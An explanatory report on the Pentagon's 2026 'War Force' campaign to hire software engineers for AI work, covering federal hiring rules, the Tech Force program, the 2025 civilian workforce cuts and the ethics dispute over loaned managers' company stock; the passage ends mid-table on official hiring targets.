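# War Force: the Pentagon's 2026 campaign to recruit software engineers for AI work

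## What War Force is and how the US government hires engineers

War Force is a campaign to recruit software engineers for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, announced it on 30 June 2026. They want to hire hundreds of engineers for two-year terms to put AI and other software to use across the military. The campaign is part of Tech Force, a government-wide program that OPM launched in December 2025 to bring mostly early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years. According to a defense official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*, the War Force hires are in addition to the 1,000 people Tech Force already wanted.

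The Pentagon announced War Force on Tuesday, 30 June 2026. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) appeared that morning, and Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026) also puts the announcement on "Tuesday". The date is easy to get wrong because much of the coverage followed in July, including *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026), which was published on 6 July while applications were still open.

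War Force recruits are civilians who join the federal civil service for a fixed term, as an accountant or a lawyer at the Pentagon might. They don't enlist, take a military rank or go through basic training. The campaign isn't looking for "trigger-pullers", as DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort* put it.

### Who does what

OPM and the Pentagon split the hiring. According to the job announcement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, OPM advertises the job, tests applicants online, reads their résumés, interviews those who remain and lists those who pass. Pentagon offices then review the list, hold their own interviews, check references, make offers and start background investigations. They also pay the people they hire. *US Tech Force*, an early 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, drew on an OPM memo to agency heads that left hiring,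 funding and the choice of projects to the agencies.

OPM can supply candidates, but it can't make a Pentagon office hire them, so it matters whether a War Force figure refers to applicants or hires. OPM's announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, mentioned attracting hundreds of applicants, while the defense official spoke of hiring hundreds.

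OPM used to pick finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows, an early-career program that ended in 2025, and agencies then decided whether to hire them. Over the program's last ten years, about half of the finalists, on average, never got a federal job. LawAI suggested this was because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired and took so long that finalists went elsewhere. Slow hiring, at least, is a risk for War Force too.

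The Pentagon office most interested in the recruits is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on data and AI. The official told Breaking Defense that CDAO was using the campaign "extensively" because many of the engineers would work on the AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon's January 2026 plan for adopting AI faster. CDAO advertised the job on its careers page, *Build with us*, appealing to people who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks".

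Other federal agencies may also hire from the list CDAO uses, because OPM wrote the USAJOBS announcement as a shared one. War Force recruits only for the Department of Defense, but an engineer who applied because of it could in principle end up working at another agency.

### The hiring rules

Most civilian federal jobs are in the **competitive service**. An agency advertises the opening, rates and ranks the applicants, and chooses from those near the top. Managers long had to choose one of the top three, but in September 2025 OPM replaced this "rule of three" with a looser "rule of many" (Bravender, 2025, *OPM unveils rule to overhaul fed hiring*). Hiring this way takes about 100 days, according to LawAI.

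The **excepted service** covers jobs outside those procedures. **Schedule A** is one of the legal authorities for filling them, and War Force uses Schedule A(r), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources For Federal Managers* describes as fellowship hiring. An agency that uses it doesn't have to rate and rank applicants, which can save a lot of time. OPM adds tests and interviews that use up some of that time, though LawAI thought they might take only a few weeks if OPM staffed them well. When their term ends, the engineers have no right to another federal job in either the competitive or the excepted service.

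Pay follows the **General Schedule**, the main federal pay scale for civilians. It has 15 grades, and salaries within a grade depend partly on where the job is. War Force recruits at GS-14, the second-highest grade. Terrill found salaries at that grade starting at $125,776. Some Pentagon offices use broader pay bands instead. USAJOBS's *Mission Engineer*, a later Tech Force posting for the department, lists the NH-4 band as equivalent to GS-14.

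The grade seems a little high for the recruits as the press described them. Defense One called them "young", a word OPM's announcement didn't use, and civil servants commonly need years to reach GS-14. Tech Force had the same mismatch from the start. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, presented it as a way to bring in early-career people but also said that most would start at GS-13 or GS-14, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

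In the civil service, a certificate is a list of qualified candidates from which a manager may hire. A **shared certificate** can be used by several agencies. Under a 2016 law, one agency does the early vetting and the others select from the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. For the first Tech Force certificates, the vetting consisted of a technical test, a résumé review and a screening interview (Federal News Network, March 2026). Agencies may use the War Force list for up to a year.

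People can wait on these lists for some time without being hired. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agency heads on 2 June 2026 that three Tech Force lists at GS-14 held 911 eligible candidates, including 431 software engineers. He asked agencies to check those lists before advertising similar jobs and to deal with causes of delay, such as the need to find interview panelists, confirm funding and start security paperwork. Four weeks later, OPM itself opened War Force as a new recruitment for a job with a new title.

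**Veterans' preference** puts qualified military veterans ahead of other candidates. In some cases it also covers the spouse or parent of a disabled or deceased veteran. For War Force, OPM doesn't use scores to rank the people who pass, so the list in effect has two tiers, with preference candidates in the upper one. Preference candidates still have to take the tests.

A **security clearance** is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after an agency investigates a person's background. A **Secret** clearance covers information whose release could seriously damage national security. A **Top Secret** clearance covers information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage, and it requires a deeper investigation. War Force applicants don't need a clearance when they apply, but they must be US citizens and eligible for one.

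Schedule A does not speed up security clearances. LawAI estimated that an average new hire waits two to six months or more for one, depending on the clearance level and on complications such as foreign business ties. Pentagon offices planned to start choosing War Force engineers in August 2026. On LawAI's figures, someone who accepted an offer at the end of that month would get a clearance between the end of October and the end of February, or later. An agency can shorten the wait with an interim clearance, which lets a person start work if a first check raises no concerns. Agencies use interim clearances unevenly, which LawAI says may be because they overestimate the chance of a later refusal.

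Because of that wait, officials can correctly report two quite different counts. One is of people "hired", meaning an agency has selected them for a job, and the other is of people "onboarded", meaning they have started work.

### The forward-deployed engineer

The War Force job is called "Forward Deployed Engineer", meaning a software engineer who works beside the people who use the software and adapts it to their needs. The job title comes from Palantir, a company that sells data software to militaries, governments and large businesses, though the military also uses "forward-deployed" to describe troops stationed close to where they may have to fight.

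Accounts of how the title "forward deployed engineer" began differ slightly. *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, an essay on the role at Palantir and elsewhere, says Palantir invented the title about two decades ago, when it was a start-up trying to combine data that organizations kept in many separate systems. Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dates the title to 2011 and treats it mainly as a clever way to raise the status of the job. In this account, Palantir took its solutions and integration engineers, who rank low at most software firms, and gave them a grander title and a nickname, "Deltas", after the Army's Delta Force.

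People who do the job tend to dislike that reading. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a thread on Palantir's forum, an engineer with 14 years in the role denies that it is sales support under another name and says it is how the company has built its products since its early days. Both accounts can be true, because a company can rename a job to attract better people and also change the work they do.

AI has made the role fashionable because general-purpose models aren't built around a customer's private data, older computer systems or the way its staff work. Many companies have bought access to powerful models but struggled to put them to use. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, reported that job postings with the title rose more than tenfold between January and August 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were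 all recruiting. The median advertised salary was over $188,000, against roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers, so the Pentagon is recruiting these engineers at a time when they are expensive to hire.

An invented example shows what the work might look like in the military. Suppose an Army maintenance unit has ten years of truck repair records. Mechanics typed them in a hurry, using their own abbreviations, and the part numbers are in a different system. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, processes English well, but it lacks the information that this shop writes "hyd lk" for a hydraulic leak, or that a certain pump fits only the newer trucks. An engineer who works in the motor pool learns these things by asking. She connects the model to the records, sets it to retrieve old repairs that resemble today's fault, and compares its suggestions with what the mechanics did.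 When a mechanic complains that it keeps recommending the wrong pump, she can fix it that week.

A programmer at headquarters would more likely work from a written list of requirements and might never meet the mechanic. The complaint about the pump would have to pass through several offices, if it was reported at all. *Pentagon campaign seeks engineers for defense AI and software modernization*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, suggests that War Force could reduce this distance between programmers and users.

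Contractors can also send engineers to work with the customer, and Palantir built its business on doing so. But a contractor's engineer answers to the seller, fits the seller's product to the unit, and does what the contract covers. A government engineer is freer to recommend a rival product or to write a small tool instead of buying one. She can also tell her superiors that something they are paying for doesn't work, which would be awkward for a vendor's employee.

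However, the government engineer also leaves, after only two years unless the agency extends the term. A company under contract can send a replacement who already knows the product, but the maintenance unit would have a tool that one person built and perhaps nobody who understands it. The DevOps.com article raises this problem of handoff and maintenance. Being close to the users may even make it worse, since a tool closely fitted to one motor pool is harder for a stranger to take over.

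It isn't clear how many of the recruits will do this kind of work. OPM promised to embed them "down to the unit level", but the defense official who described the plan to Breaking Defense added "in some cases", and most of the posts are in the Washington area. An engineer could do most of the sample duties on USAJOBS without working with a unit's mechanics. They include joining interagency working groups and strategic planning sessions, and modernizing the automated systems that test and release new code.

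## 2015 to 2025: short-term technologists at the Pentagon and the loss of civilian staff

The Pentagon has been hiring technologists for short terms since 2015, when it created the Defense Digital Service (DDS). This small office recruited engineers and designers, many from technology companies, to work on urgent software problems for about two years each. In 2016 it ran Hack the Pentagon, which paid outside hackers to find security flaws in the department's public websites. Its staff also helped build tools for withdrawing from Afghanistan, sending aid to Ukraine and detecting drones, according to WLS-AM's *Pentagon's Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025), which summarizes reporting by Politico.

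By April 2025 DDS had 14 staff, roughly one for every 55,000 civilians at the department. A team that size can handle a few emergencies, but it can't put an engineer in every unit that wants one or maintain everything it has built. Fixed terms also meant that DDS had to keep recruiting just to stay the same size. Under a hiring freeze, such an office empties within a few years even if nobody quits early. War Force, with its two-year terms, has the same weakness.

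In 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to move AI from research into everyday military use. In 2022 the department merged the center with DDS and its main data offices to form CDAO. DDS kept its name and its own director within the much larger organization.

The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded in March 2021 that a shortage of skilled people was the greatest obstacle to using AI for national security. It proposed an academy to train technologists in return for years of government service, and a reserve of civilians to work for the government part-time. Either would probably have kept people connected to the government longer than a two-year job does.

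The Pentagon also didn't know how many AI specialists it had. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department had not formally defined its AI workforce or identified who belonged to it. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for doing both and set a timetable. The occupational figures GAO published in June 2026 still list Pentagon civilians in broad groups, such as "professional" and "administrative", with no count of AI staff, so it is hard to tell how many of the people who left in 2025 had the skills War Force is meant to recruit.

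### Related civilian programs

Civilian agencies tried similar programs, most of them small. The Biden administration created the US Digital Corps in 2021 for people at the start of their careers, and its 2024 cohort had 70 fellows. LawAI found that the administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people across the government between October 2023 and October 2024. If War Force hired 250 engineers, it would bring one department about as many people as the Talent Surge brought the whole government in a year. Tech Force's target is 1,000 people a year.

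These headcounts show how the programs compared at getting recruits into jobs, which depended a good deal on who employed them. They show little about what the recruits built or whether it lasted.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings, purchasing and some technology for other agencies, hired the Digital Corps fellows itself. It then asked fellows and agencies what they wanted and lent the fellows out, so a fellow had a job before an agency had found room for another person on its payroll.

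The Presidential Management Fellows program, which covered many professions, left that step until last, and about half of its finalists never got a federal job. OPM chose 825 finalists for the class of 2024. If they did no better than average, more than 400 of them were never hired.

The obstacles to hiring the finalists had little to do with their ability. No agency had promised to hire them, and a manager could avoid OPM's fee by finding an equally good candidate through an ordinary advertisement. Slow hiring was probably a bigger problem with the best finalists, who were the most likely to have another offer by the time an agency was ready.

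LawAI thought Tech Force resembled the Presidential Management Fellows more than the Digital Corps. War Force has the same design, so far more engineers could again qualify than are hired.

Kupor has contrasted Tech Force with the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration created to send technologists into agencies, mostly to work project by project. He told reporters in December 2025 that Tech Force recruits would be full-time agency employees and would work on whatever agency leaders thought most important, Federal News Network reported. That could give them more influence than technologists brought in for a project, but it also requires agencies that are able to pay them and willing to employ them.

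By then the second Trump administration had closed or remade some of the older programs. It had renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. More than 20 engineers, data scientists and product managers resigned from the service in February 2025, saying they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services", according to WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*. In March GSA closed 18F, its in-house team of software developers and designers.

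The Digital Corps lasted longer. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). At the ceremony, Kupor told the fellows that "this government has starved for talent".

### How the Pentagon cut its civilian staff

The cuts began on 28 January 2025, when OPM emailed federal employees an offer called deferred resignation. Anyone who agreed to resign by 30 September could, with some exceptions, stop working and keep full pay and benefits until then. Employees accepted by replying with the word "Resign". According to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (May 2026), a report on the Pentagon's cuts, about 550 Army employees later said they had never meant to apply, and officials thought the count might have included out-of-office messages.

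In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reduction of 5% to 8% in the department's civilian staff. On 28 February he also froze civilian hiring, writing in a memo that no one could fill a vacant civilian post "unless approved by me", as quoted in Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The department allowed exemptions, including for jobs essential to national security, and its contract auditors got one for an IT specialist. The freeze was still in effect in January 2026.

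In March Hegseth opened a second round of deferred resignations, for Pentagon staff only, and offered early retirement. He also issued a memo on rebuilding the workforce, which Terrill describes as a plan to remove redundant and bureaucratic steps through automation and other technology. Hegseth expected the department to end up with fewer civilian positions and "increased resources in the areas where we need them most". War Force fits the second part of that plan fairly well.

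Jennifer Hay, director of the Defense Digital Service (DDS), told Politico that she and her staff had expected to take part in DOGE's work on automating Pentagon operations and adopting AI. Instead, nearly all of them decided in April to resign under pressure from DOGE, according to Chatterjee's *Pentagon’s ‘SWAT team of nerds’ resigns en masse*. "Either we die quickly or we die slowly," Hay said of the choice, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*. Of the team's 14 members, 11 planned to take deferred resignation, and Hay and two others were leaving separately.

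A Pentagon spokesman said CDAO would take over the office's functions. The 14 people who left were a tiny share of a workforce of more than 700,000, but their departure is the clearest known case of the Pentagon losing the kind of staff it advertised for 14 months later.

More than 70,000 people across the department applied for deferred resignation, and officials approved about three-quarters of the applications. By the end of 2025, 46,229 people had left this way. Most left at the end of September, when their paid leave ended. The civilian workforce fell by 40,799 between 1 September and 1 October, more than half of the year's total decline.

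GAO recorded no layoffs at the Pentagon between late June and early October 2025, and fewer than 30 over the next three months. Over that half-year, the department ended the employment of almost 7,000 others for reasons such as poor performance or the end of a temporary job. The planned mass dismissal of probationary employees, who are new to their posts and easier to remove, got a lot of attention, but lawsuits limited it. The Pentagon dismissed 1,573 of them in 2025, close to the average of 1,690 a year from 2016 to 2024.

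The hiring freeze reduced the civilian workforce more than the resignations did. The Pentagon hired 33,781 civilians in 2025, about 59,500 fewer than usual. Departures were below average until August, perhaps because people who would have left anyway waited for the paid leave. They then rose far above average, and about 19,300 more people than usual left over the full year. The missing hires and extra departures total roughly 78,800, close to the actual drop of 78,375 that GAO reported in May. About three-quarters of the reduction therefore came from jobs the Pentagon would normally have filled.

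This supports the main argument of Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts*, that the government's failure to fill empty jobs matters more than the number of departures. It also means that most of the staff losses were not firings.

The freeze especially reduced the number of new staff. Between December 2024 and January 2026, the number of Pentagon civilians in a probationary, trial or similar early period fell 28%, from 162,899 to 116,539. Probationary employees left at about the same rate as everyone else in 2025, around 14%, according to a separate GAO review. The group shrank so much because people completed their probation and too few new hires replaced them.

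### How many people the department lost

The figure in most coverage of War Force comes from GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), published on 17 June, two weeks before the campaign began. The Pentagon had 778,188 civilian employees in December 2024 and 695,248 in January 2026:

778,188 − 695,248 = 82,940

82,940 ÷ 778,188 = 10.7%

That net reduction is well above the 5% to 8% Hegseth had asked for. Over the period, 116,089 people left and the department hired 32,330, which would give a fall of 83,759. GAO attributes small differences between such calculations and the reported figure partly to employees moving on and off unpaid leave.

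Other totals differ because the people counting them used different dates or included different employees.

| Count | Start | End | Fall | What it covers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GAO, June 2026 | 778,188 | 695,248 | 82,940 (10.7%) | December 2024 to January 2026; the final count leaves out staff in nonpay status |
| GAO, May 2026 | 793,155 | 714,780 | 78,375 (9.9%) | 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026; includes staff in nonpay status |

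GAO published two different totals for the workforce within three weeks. Both are correct, because the higher total also counts people in nonpay status, meaning those on unpaid leave, furlough or suspension.

Press figures vary more. California Insider's *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015* used OPM data to put the department at 709,352 employees, about 63,000 fewer than its 2024 peak of 772,549. The Association of Defense Communities' *‘War Force’ Pushes for Hiring AI Engineers* (2026) put the loss at "nearly 100,000" over two years but gave no source. GAO's figure of 82,940 is the better one to use because GAO explains its method.

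Writers also confuse gross and net losses in government-wide numbers. GAO counted 377,722 departures from 22 large agencies, but those agencies also hired 127,360 people, and their combined workforce fell by about 256,000. Writers who say the government "lost" 377,722 employees are using the gross number. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* gives a slightly higher gross count, 386,826, for the period from 20 January 2025 to January 2026.

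#### Technical staff and IT staff

Much of the coverage also mentions the Pentagon's loss of "technical" employees. GAO's tables show that 24,366 of them left between 29 June and 4 October 2025, and another 2,787 by 10 January 2026. Most were not engineers, though readers of an article about recruiting software engineers could assume they were.

Dawn Locke, the GAO director who led the review, said in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE’s downsizing impacts at DOD* (2026) that the category can include computer operators, dental assistants, nursing assistants and data entry specialists. These jobs generally require vocational or on-the-job training but not a college degree. The main federal job series for IT specialists falls under "administrative" instead, and computer scientists fall under "professional".

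The larger number looks doubtful even as a count of technical workers such as dental assistants and computer operators. From one quarter to the next, technical departures fell by 89% and total departures fell by 59%, but blue-collar departures rose from at most about 1,400 to 3,404. Hiring followed the same pattern, with technical hires falling from 2,050 to 783 and blue-collar hires rising from 420 to 1,811.

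GAO doesn't explain these swings. The Pentagon may have classified many blue-collar workers as technical in the first quarter and corrected this in the second. If so, the 24,366 includes many mechanics and warehouse workers.

The more useful figure is the reported loss of about 7,600 IT employees, but it is less certain because Terrill took it from another outlet's report and didn't say which months it covers or whether it allows for new hires. It also can't be a count of lost software engineers. Some were presumably among the 7,600, but IT employees also include people who ran a base's network or answered help desk calls and may never have written software for a living.

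The figure still gives a sense of scale. If War Force hired 760 people, near the top of what "hundreds" could mean, it would replace a tenth of that figure. The new hires would also have different skills and leave after two years.

### Is the government rehiring what it cut?

Critics of the cuts see War Force and Tech Force as an attempt to replace skills the government had just discarded. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, pointed out that Kupor was now promoting technology fellowships, job sites for students and job postings shared by several agencies, all of which the Biden administration had used.

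The administration can reasonably answer that it never meant to keep the same workforce. Hegseth presented the cuts as a way to make the government "more efficient and responsive", and Kupor defended the reductions at OPM on fiscal grounds. If software can do data entry, a department that loses data entry clerks and hires engineers is following the plan. Kupor also argues that the government needs younger staff, since only about 7% of federal employees are under 30. He also wants it to test applicants' skills formally instead of relying on their self-assessments.

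A little evidence suggests that this can work. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with goods such as fuel and spare parts, automated some of its human resources work during the cuts. Officials there told GAO that this reduced manual tasks by 30%. Of the 12 Pentagon organizations GAO examined closely, eight reported measurable benefits from the reductions, such as a better-organized workforce, and nine reported problems, including overstretched staff. GAO did most of these interviews in the summer of 2025, before the largest wave of departures, so both the benefits and the problems could have changed a lot since.

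The order of events is harder to defend, because the Pentagon let people go before it looked for many of the engineers who were to automate the work. War Force opened 15 months after Hegseth's memo, and its first recruits could not start for some months after that, so people still had to do the work by hand in the meantime.

Deferred resignation was also a poor way to choose who should leave. Everyone who accepted stopped working but kept their pay, usually for five to nine months, DefenseScoop reported. That is worth most to people who can easily find another job, as good software engineers usually can. GAO later found that the government as a whole had paid $9.5 billion in 2025 to employees who weren't working, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026).

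Managers could request exemptions to keep people they needed. U.S. Space Command, for example, requested them for 23 positions and described the special skills each one required. But Hegseth had said that exemptions from the Pentagon's own resignation program should be rare, and some organizations asked for fewer as a result. The Defense Contract Audit Agency didn't request one for its auditors because it had too many of them for the exemption to count as rare.

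Before cutting civilian staff, the Pentagon is required by federal law to study the effects on workload, readiness and other matters. GAO found that some organizations may not have fully done this for the deferred resignations. It also found that the Pentagon had no plan to collect lessons afterwards, and the Pentagon agreed to make one. Without such a study, neither Hegseth nor his critics can show in detail which skills the Pentagon lost.

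The criticism that the Pentagon is rehiring for skills it lost is fair in the case of DDS. Its engineers had the skills and were willing to work on automation, and the office that took over its functions is now recruiting people to do similar work. For the wider department, the evidence supports a milder criticism. In 2025 the Pentagon hired little more than a third of its usual number of civilians and paid tens of thousands of people to leave without looking closely enough at what they knew, before finding that it wanted more engineers.

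"New hires do not inherently mitigate or offset the effects" of losing staff, a GAO spokesperson told Columbia Gorge News, speaking of the government as a whole. Newcomers have to learn how the department works, and many of the people who could have taught them have left. According to GAO's tables, 79,039 Pentagon civilians left in the second half of 2025, and 56,544 of them were permanent career employees. Some of those employees might have maintained the software that War Force engineers will leave behind.

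The cuts also reached OPM, the agency that runs the recruiting, which shrank from 3,037 employees to 2,006, a fall of 34%. GAO warned that the losses had reduced what OPM could do and risked worsening existing skills gaps, HR Dive reported. OPM then had to assess the War Force applicants and list those who qualified with this smaller staff.

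## December 2025 to June 2026: the Tech Force program and its first hires

OPM launched Tech Force on 15 December 2025. The government pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*. On the day of the launch, OPM sent agency heads a memo titled "Building the AI Workforce of the Future". OPM (2025) explained in a covering note that the memo also covered fellowships for project managers and data scientists and a volunteer program for students. Agencies had one week to name a contact for each program. OPM also asked each agency to put a political appointee and a member of its hiring team in charge of early-career recruiting.

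The plan was to hire about 1,000 people a year with skills in software, AI, cybersecurity, data or technical project management. OPM would find and test candidates, and agencies would handle the rest. According to LawAI, each agency's Tech Force team would report directly to the head of the agency or to someone the head picked. Such a team can overrule a middle manager who doesn't want an old system replaced, but it can also become cut off from the people who run that system. LawAI thought the teams might become "quite insular". Kupor told Nextgov/FCW in May that many recruits would work in self-contained Tech Force teams, while some would join existing units. War Force later emphasized the second arrangement, promising engineers who would work inside military units.

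Congress had set aside no money for the program, and agencies had to pay the salaries from their own budgets. At the salaries Kupor announced in December, roughly $130,000 to $195,000, a full cohort of 1,000 would cost $130 million to $195 million a year before benefits. That is very little for the government as a whole, but an agency that wanted 20 engineers needed $2.6 million to $3.9 million a year for a program that hadn't existed when it planned its budget.

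Kupor (2025) argued for short terms in *Making Government Cool Again*. About 22% of workers outside the federal government are under 30, roughly three times the federal share, and he partly blamed the government's habit of advertising secure jobs for life. He thought young engineers cared more about hard problems and good managers than about job security. If they could spend two years in government and then move to well-paid jobs at technology companies, he expected others to see this and apply, creating a "flywheel" that would supply recruits for decades.

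The Pentagon was part of Tech Force from the beginning. OPM listed it among the departments taking part, and Kupor's first example of the work was using AI on defense problems.

### What the partner companies give and get

OPM announced 29 partner companies at the launch, including Apple, Google's public-sector business, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and other military equipment. Nine more joined on 8 June 2026, among them Cisco, Scale AI and Cognition AI. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* put the total at 37 rather than 38, probably because one of the nine, Moveworks, belongs to ServiceNow, which was already a partner.

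The companies offer training, certificates and talks by their chief executives. They agree to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs but don't promise to hire them. OPM plans a recruiting fair where engineers can meet the companies at the end of their terms. The companies also nominate employees to work for the government temporarily.

In return, the companies get an early look at engineers whom OPM has tested and an agency has employed for two years. Kupor also presented the loan of managers as a chance for mid-career people to develop. He didn't mention that the managers return knowing how a government customer works, which is useful to a company that sells to agencies.

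OPM wanted more than 100 managers on loan from technology companies, or about one for every ten recruits. LawAI expected the companies to supply most or all of the program's managers. Many of the new civil servants would therefore take instructions from someone still employed by a technology company.

### The dispute over company stock

The managers take unpaid leave from their companies instead of resigning, and draw a government salary. Technology companies give much of their staff's pay as restricted stock units, which are promises of company shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in installments over several years. Employees usually forfeit the remaining installments if they resign, but keep receiving them while on leave.

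Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone outside the government to pay a federal employee for government work, and both the payer and the employee can go to prison. Section 208 forbids employees to work on government matters in which they have a financial interest. In January 2026, Kevin Hennecken, the OPM adviser who became director of Tech Force, asked the Justice Department whether section 209 allowed managers to keep their stock. He told the department to assume that section 208 would be handled separately.

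The Justice Department told OPM on 4 February that they could, and gave its reasons a month later. Its *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A large public company awards an employee stock in December 2024, to vest in equal quarterly installments over three years. In January 2026 the employee takes unpaid leave to work for a federal agency for 12 months, during which four of the 12 installments vest. If the award were worth $300,000 (a sum invented here), the employee would receive $100,000 of company stock while working for the government.

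The department concluded that this is generally legal because section 209 covers only pay *for* government work, meaning there must be "an intentional, direct link" between the money and the government job. In the hypothetical case, the company promised the stock for earlier work, before anyone had discussed Tech Force. It would deliver the same shares on the same dates if the employee had kept working there or taken parental leave.

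To look for a link, the department weighs six things:

- how much business the company does with the agency
- whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf
- whether the company says it is paying for government service
- whether the circumstances suggest some other motive for the payment
- whether people outside government get the same benefit
- whether the payments follow rules that have nothing to do with government service

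The approval came with conditions. The department advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary stock awards, since a generous award just before or after a nomination could look like a reward for joining the government. Companies might break the law if they granted new stock during the government job, or if they gave people on government leave better health insurance than colleagues on leave for other jobs. The opinion did not cover top executives' pay packages or stock in start-ups.

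Some of the facts OPM gave the department didn't describe the managers well. OPM said the typical recruit was young and relatively inexperienced. But its spokesperson said the ruling would mainly serve the managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), and Kupor had called these people "mid-career private sector executives". OPM also said that Tech Force employees would work on separate technology projects and wouldn't hold policymaking posts. Yet it was advertising the program to engineers on USAJOBS with the promise of "unparalleled exposure to policymaking", and Defense One found similar wording in the War Force announcement. OPM didn't contradict itself, because exposure to policymaking isn't a policymaking job, but a manager whose team reports to the head of an agency is well placed to influence what the agency buys.

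The imaginary company also has many kinds of customers, while Anduril sells mainly to the military, so a manager Anduril lent to the Pentagon would be a harder case. The department thought it might be sensible to send an employee somewhere else when their company has unusually strong ties to an agency, but it didn't think the law required this.

#### The objections and the government's answer

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the real danger was section 208, which the opinion only touched on. He said someone advising the government on AI while holding stock in an AI company would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents federal employees, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked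 why the government was replacing its technologists with people who might still be beholden to a company. She argued that if the government thought the newcomers were better, they should leave their old jobs first.

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) responded on the question of pay, writing that nearly everyone the government might want from the private sector has unvested stock and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable". The imaginary case supports his point. By January 2026 the employee has received four installments and has eight to come, so resigning would cost her $200,000, slightly more than the highest annual salary Kupor had announced for Tech Force. Few people would accept that. Kupor also saw no reason to treat stock earned in earlier years as payment for government service.

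That is a good answer to the charge that companies would be paying civil servants, but it doesn't address Painter's worry about what the managers would decide while they held the stock. The government's safeguard against that is recusal, which requires a manager to stay out of any matter affecting her own company. Suppose a manager on leave from Microsoft leads a team choosing an AI model for an agency's staff. Microsoft sells access to AI models, so even a decision to buy from Google affects it, and she has to stay out of the decision. If much of her team's work is like this, she can't do much of her job, but if the agency reads the rule more loosely, Painter's objection stands. The Justice Department left it to agencies to set recusal policies, and Painter said it was hard to know how easily recusal would work until the managers had assignments.

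The issue mostly doesn't arise for War Force's engineers, who apply individually through an open announcement. An engineer who quits a company to join the Pentagon has usually given up her unvested stock, though Section 208 still applies to any shares she owns. The ruling could help an engineer whose employer gives her leave so that she doesn't have to quit, since the department wrote that its reasoning might extend to others in a similar position. If the Pentagon takes loaned managers, War Force engineers could also end up working for one.

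By late May 2026, only three or four such managers were going through the paperwork, Kupor said. The first was due to start at OPM the following week.

### From 35,000 interested people to ten at work

Applications for the software engineering jobs closed on 2 February 2026. Applicants needed no degree and only one year of relevant experience, which could include internships, volunteering and student organizations. Officially, that experience had to match the level of a GS-13 job, so work in a student organization could in principle help someone qualify for a GS-14 job. The Digital Corps, by comparison, starts its fellows at GS-9, with a salary of $86,000 in Washington. A person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience usual at GS-14 and that their pay might hurt morale among their new colleagues. OPM's defenders can reply that the government loses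 good engineers to companies because it pays too little.

About 35,000 people had expressed interest in the program, and just under 10,000 had applied by March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). A contractor ran the technical test, an online coding exam, and applicants had to set aside at least 90 minutes for it. OPM rejected anyone whose résumé was longer than two pages.

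OPM released its first two shared certificates in March, with 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists. A third followed in mid-April with 163 people, including product managers. The three certificates totaled 717 candidates, about 7% of the number who had applied by March. FedScoop reported that some agencies had made offers by then, but Kupor wasn't sure whether anyone had started work. Sam Corcos, the Treasury Department's chief information officer, said he had "already recruited over 100 people". He didn't make clear whether they had started or only had offers.

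The first recruit, who had graduated from college the year before, started at OPM in early May. On 27 May Hennecken told an industry audience that agencies had hired about 200 people, about ten of whom had started work. He expected the number at work to pass 100 in June, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). If Corcos was counting people he had selected, Treasury accounted for about half of the 200.

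Officials had been lowering their sights for some time.

| Date | Who | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kupor | 1,000 people hired by the end of March 2026 |
| December 2025 | OPM's outline for the program | A pilot group by spring 2026, and the first full cohort by September |
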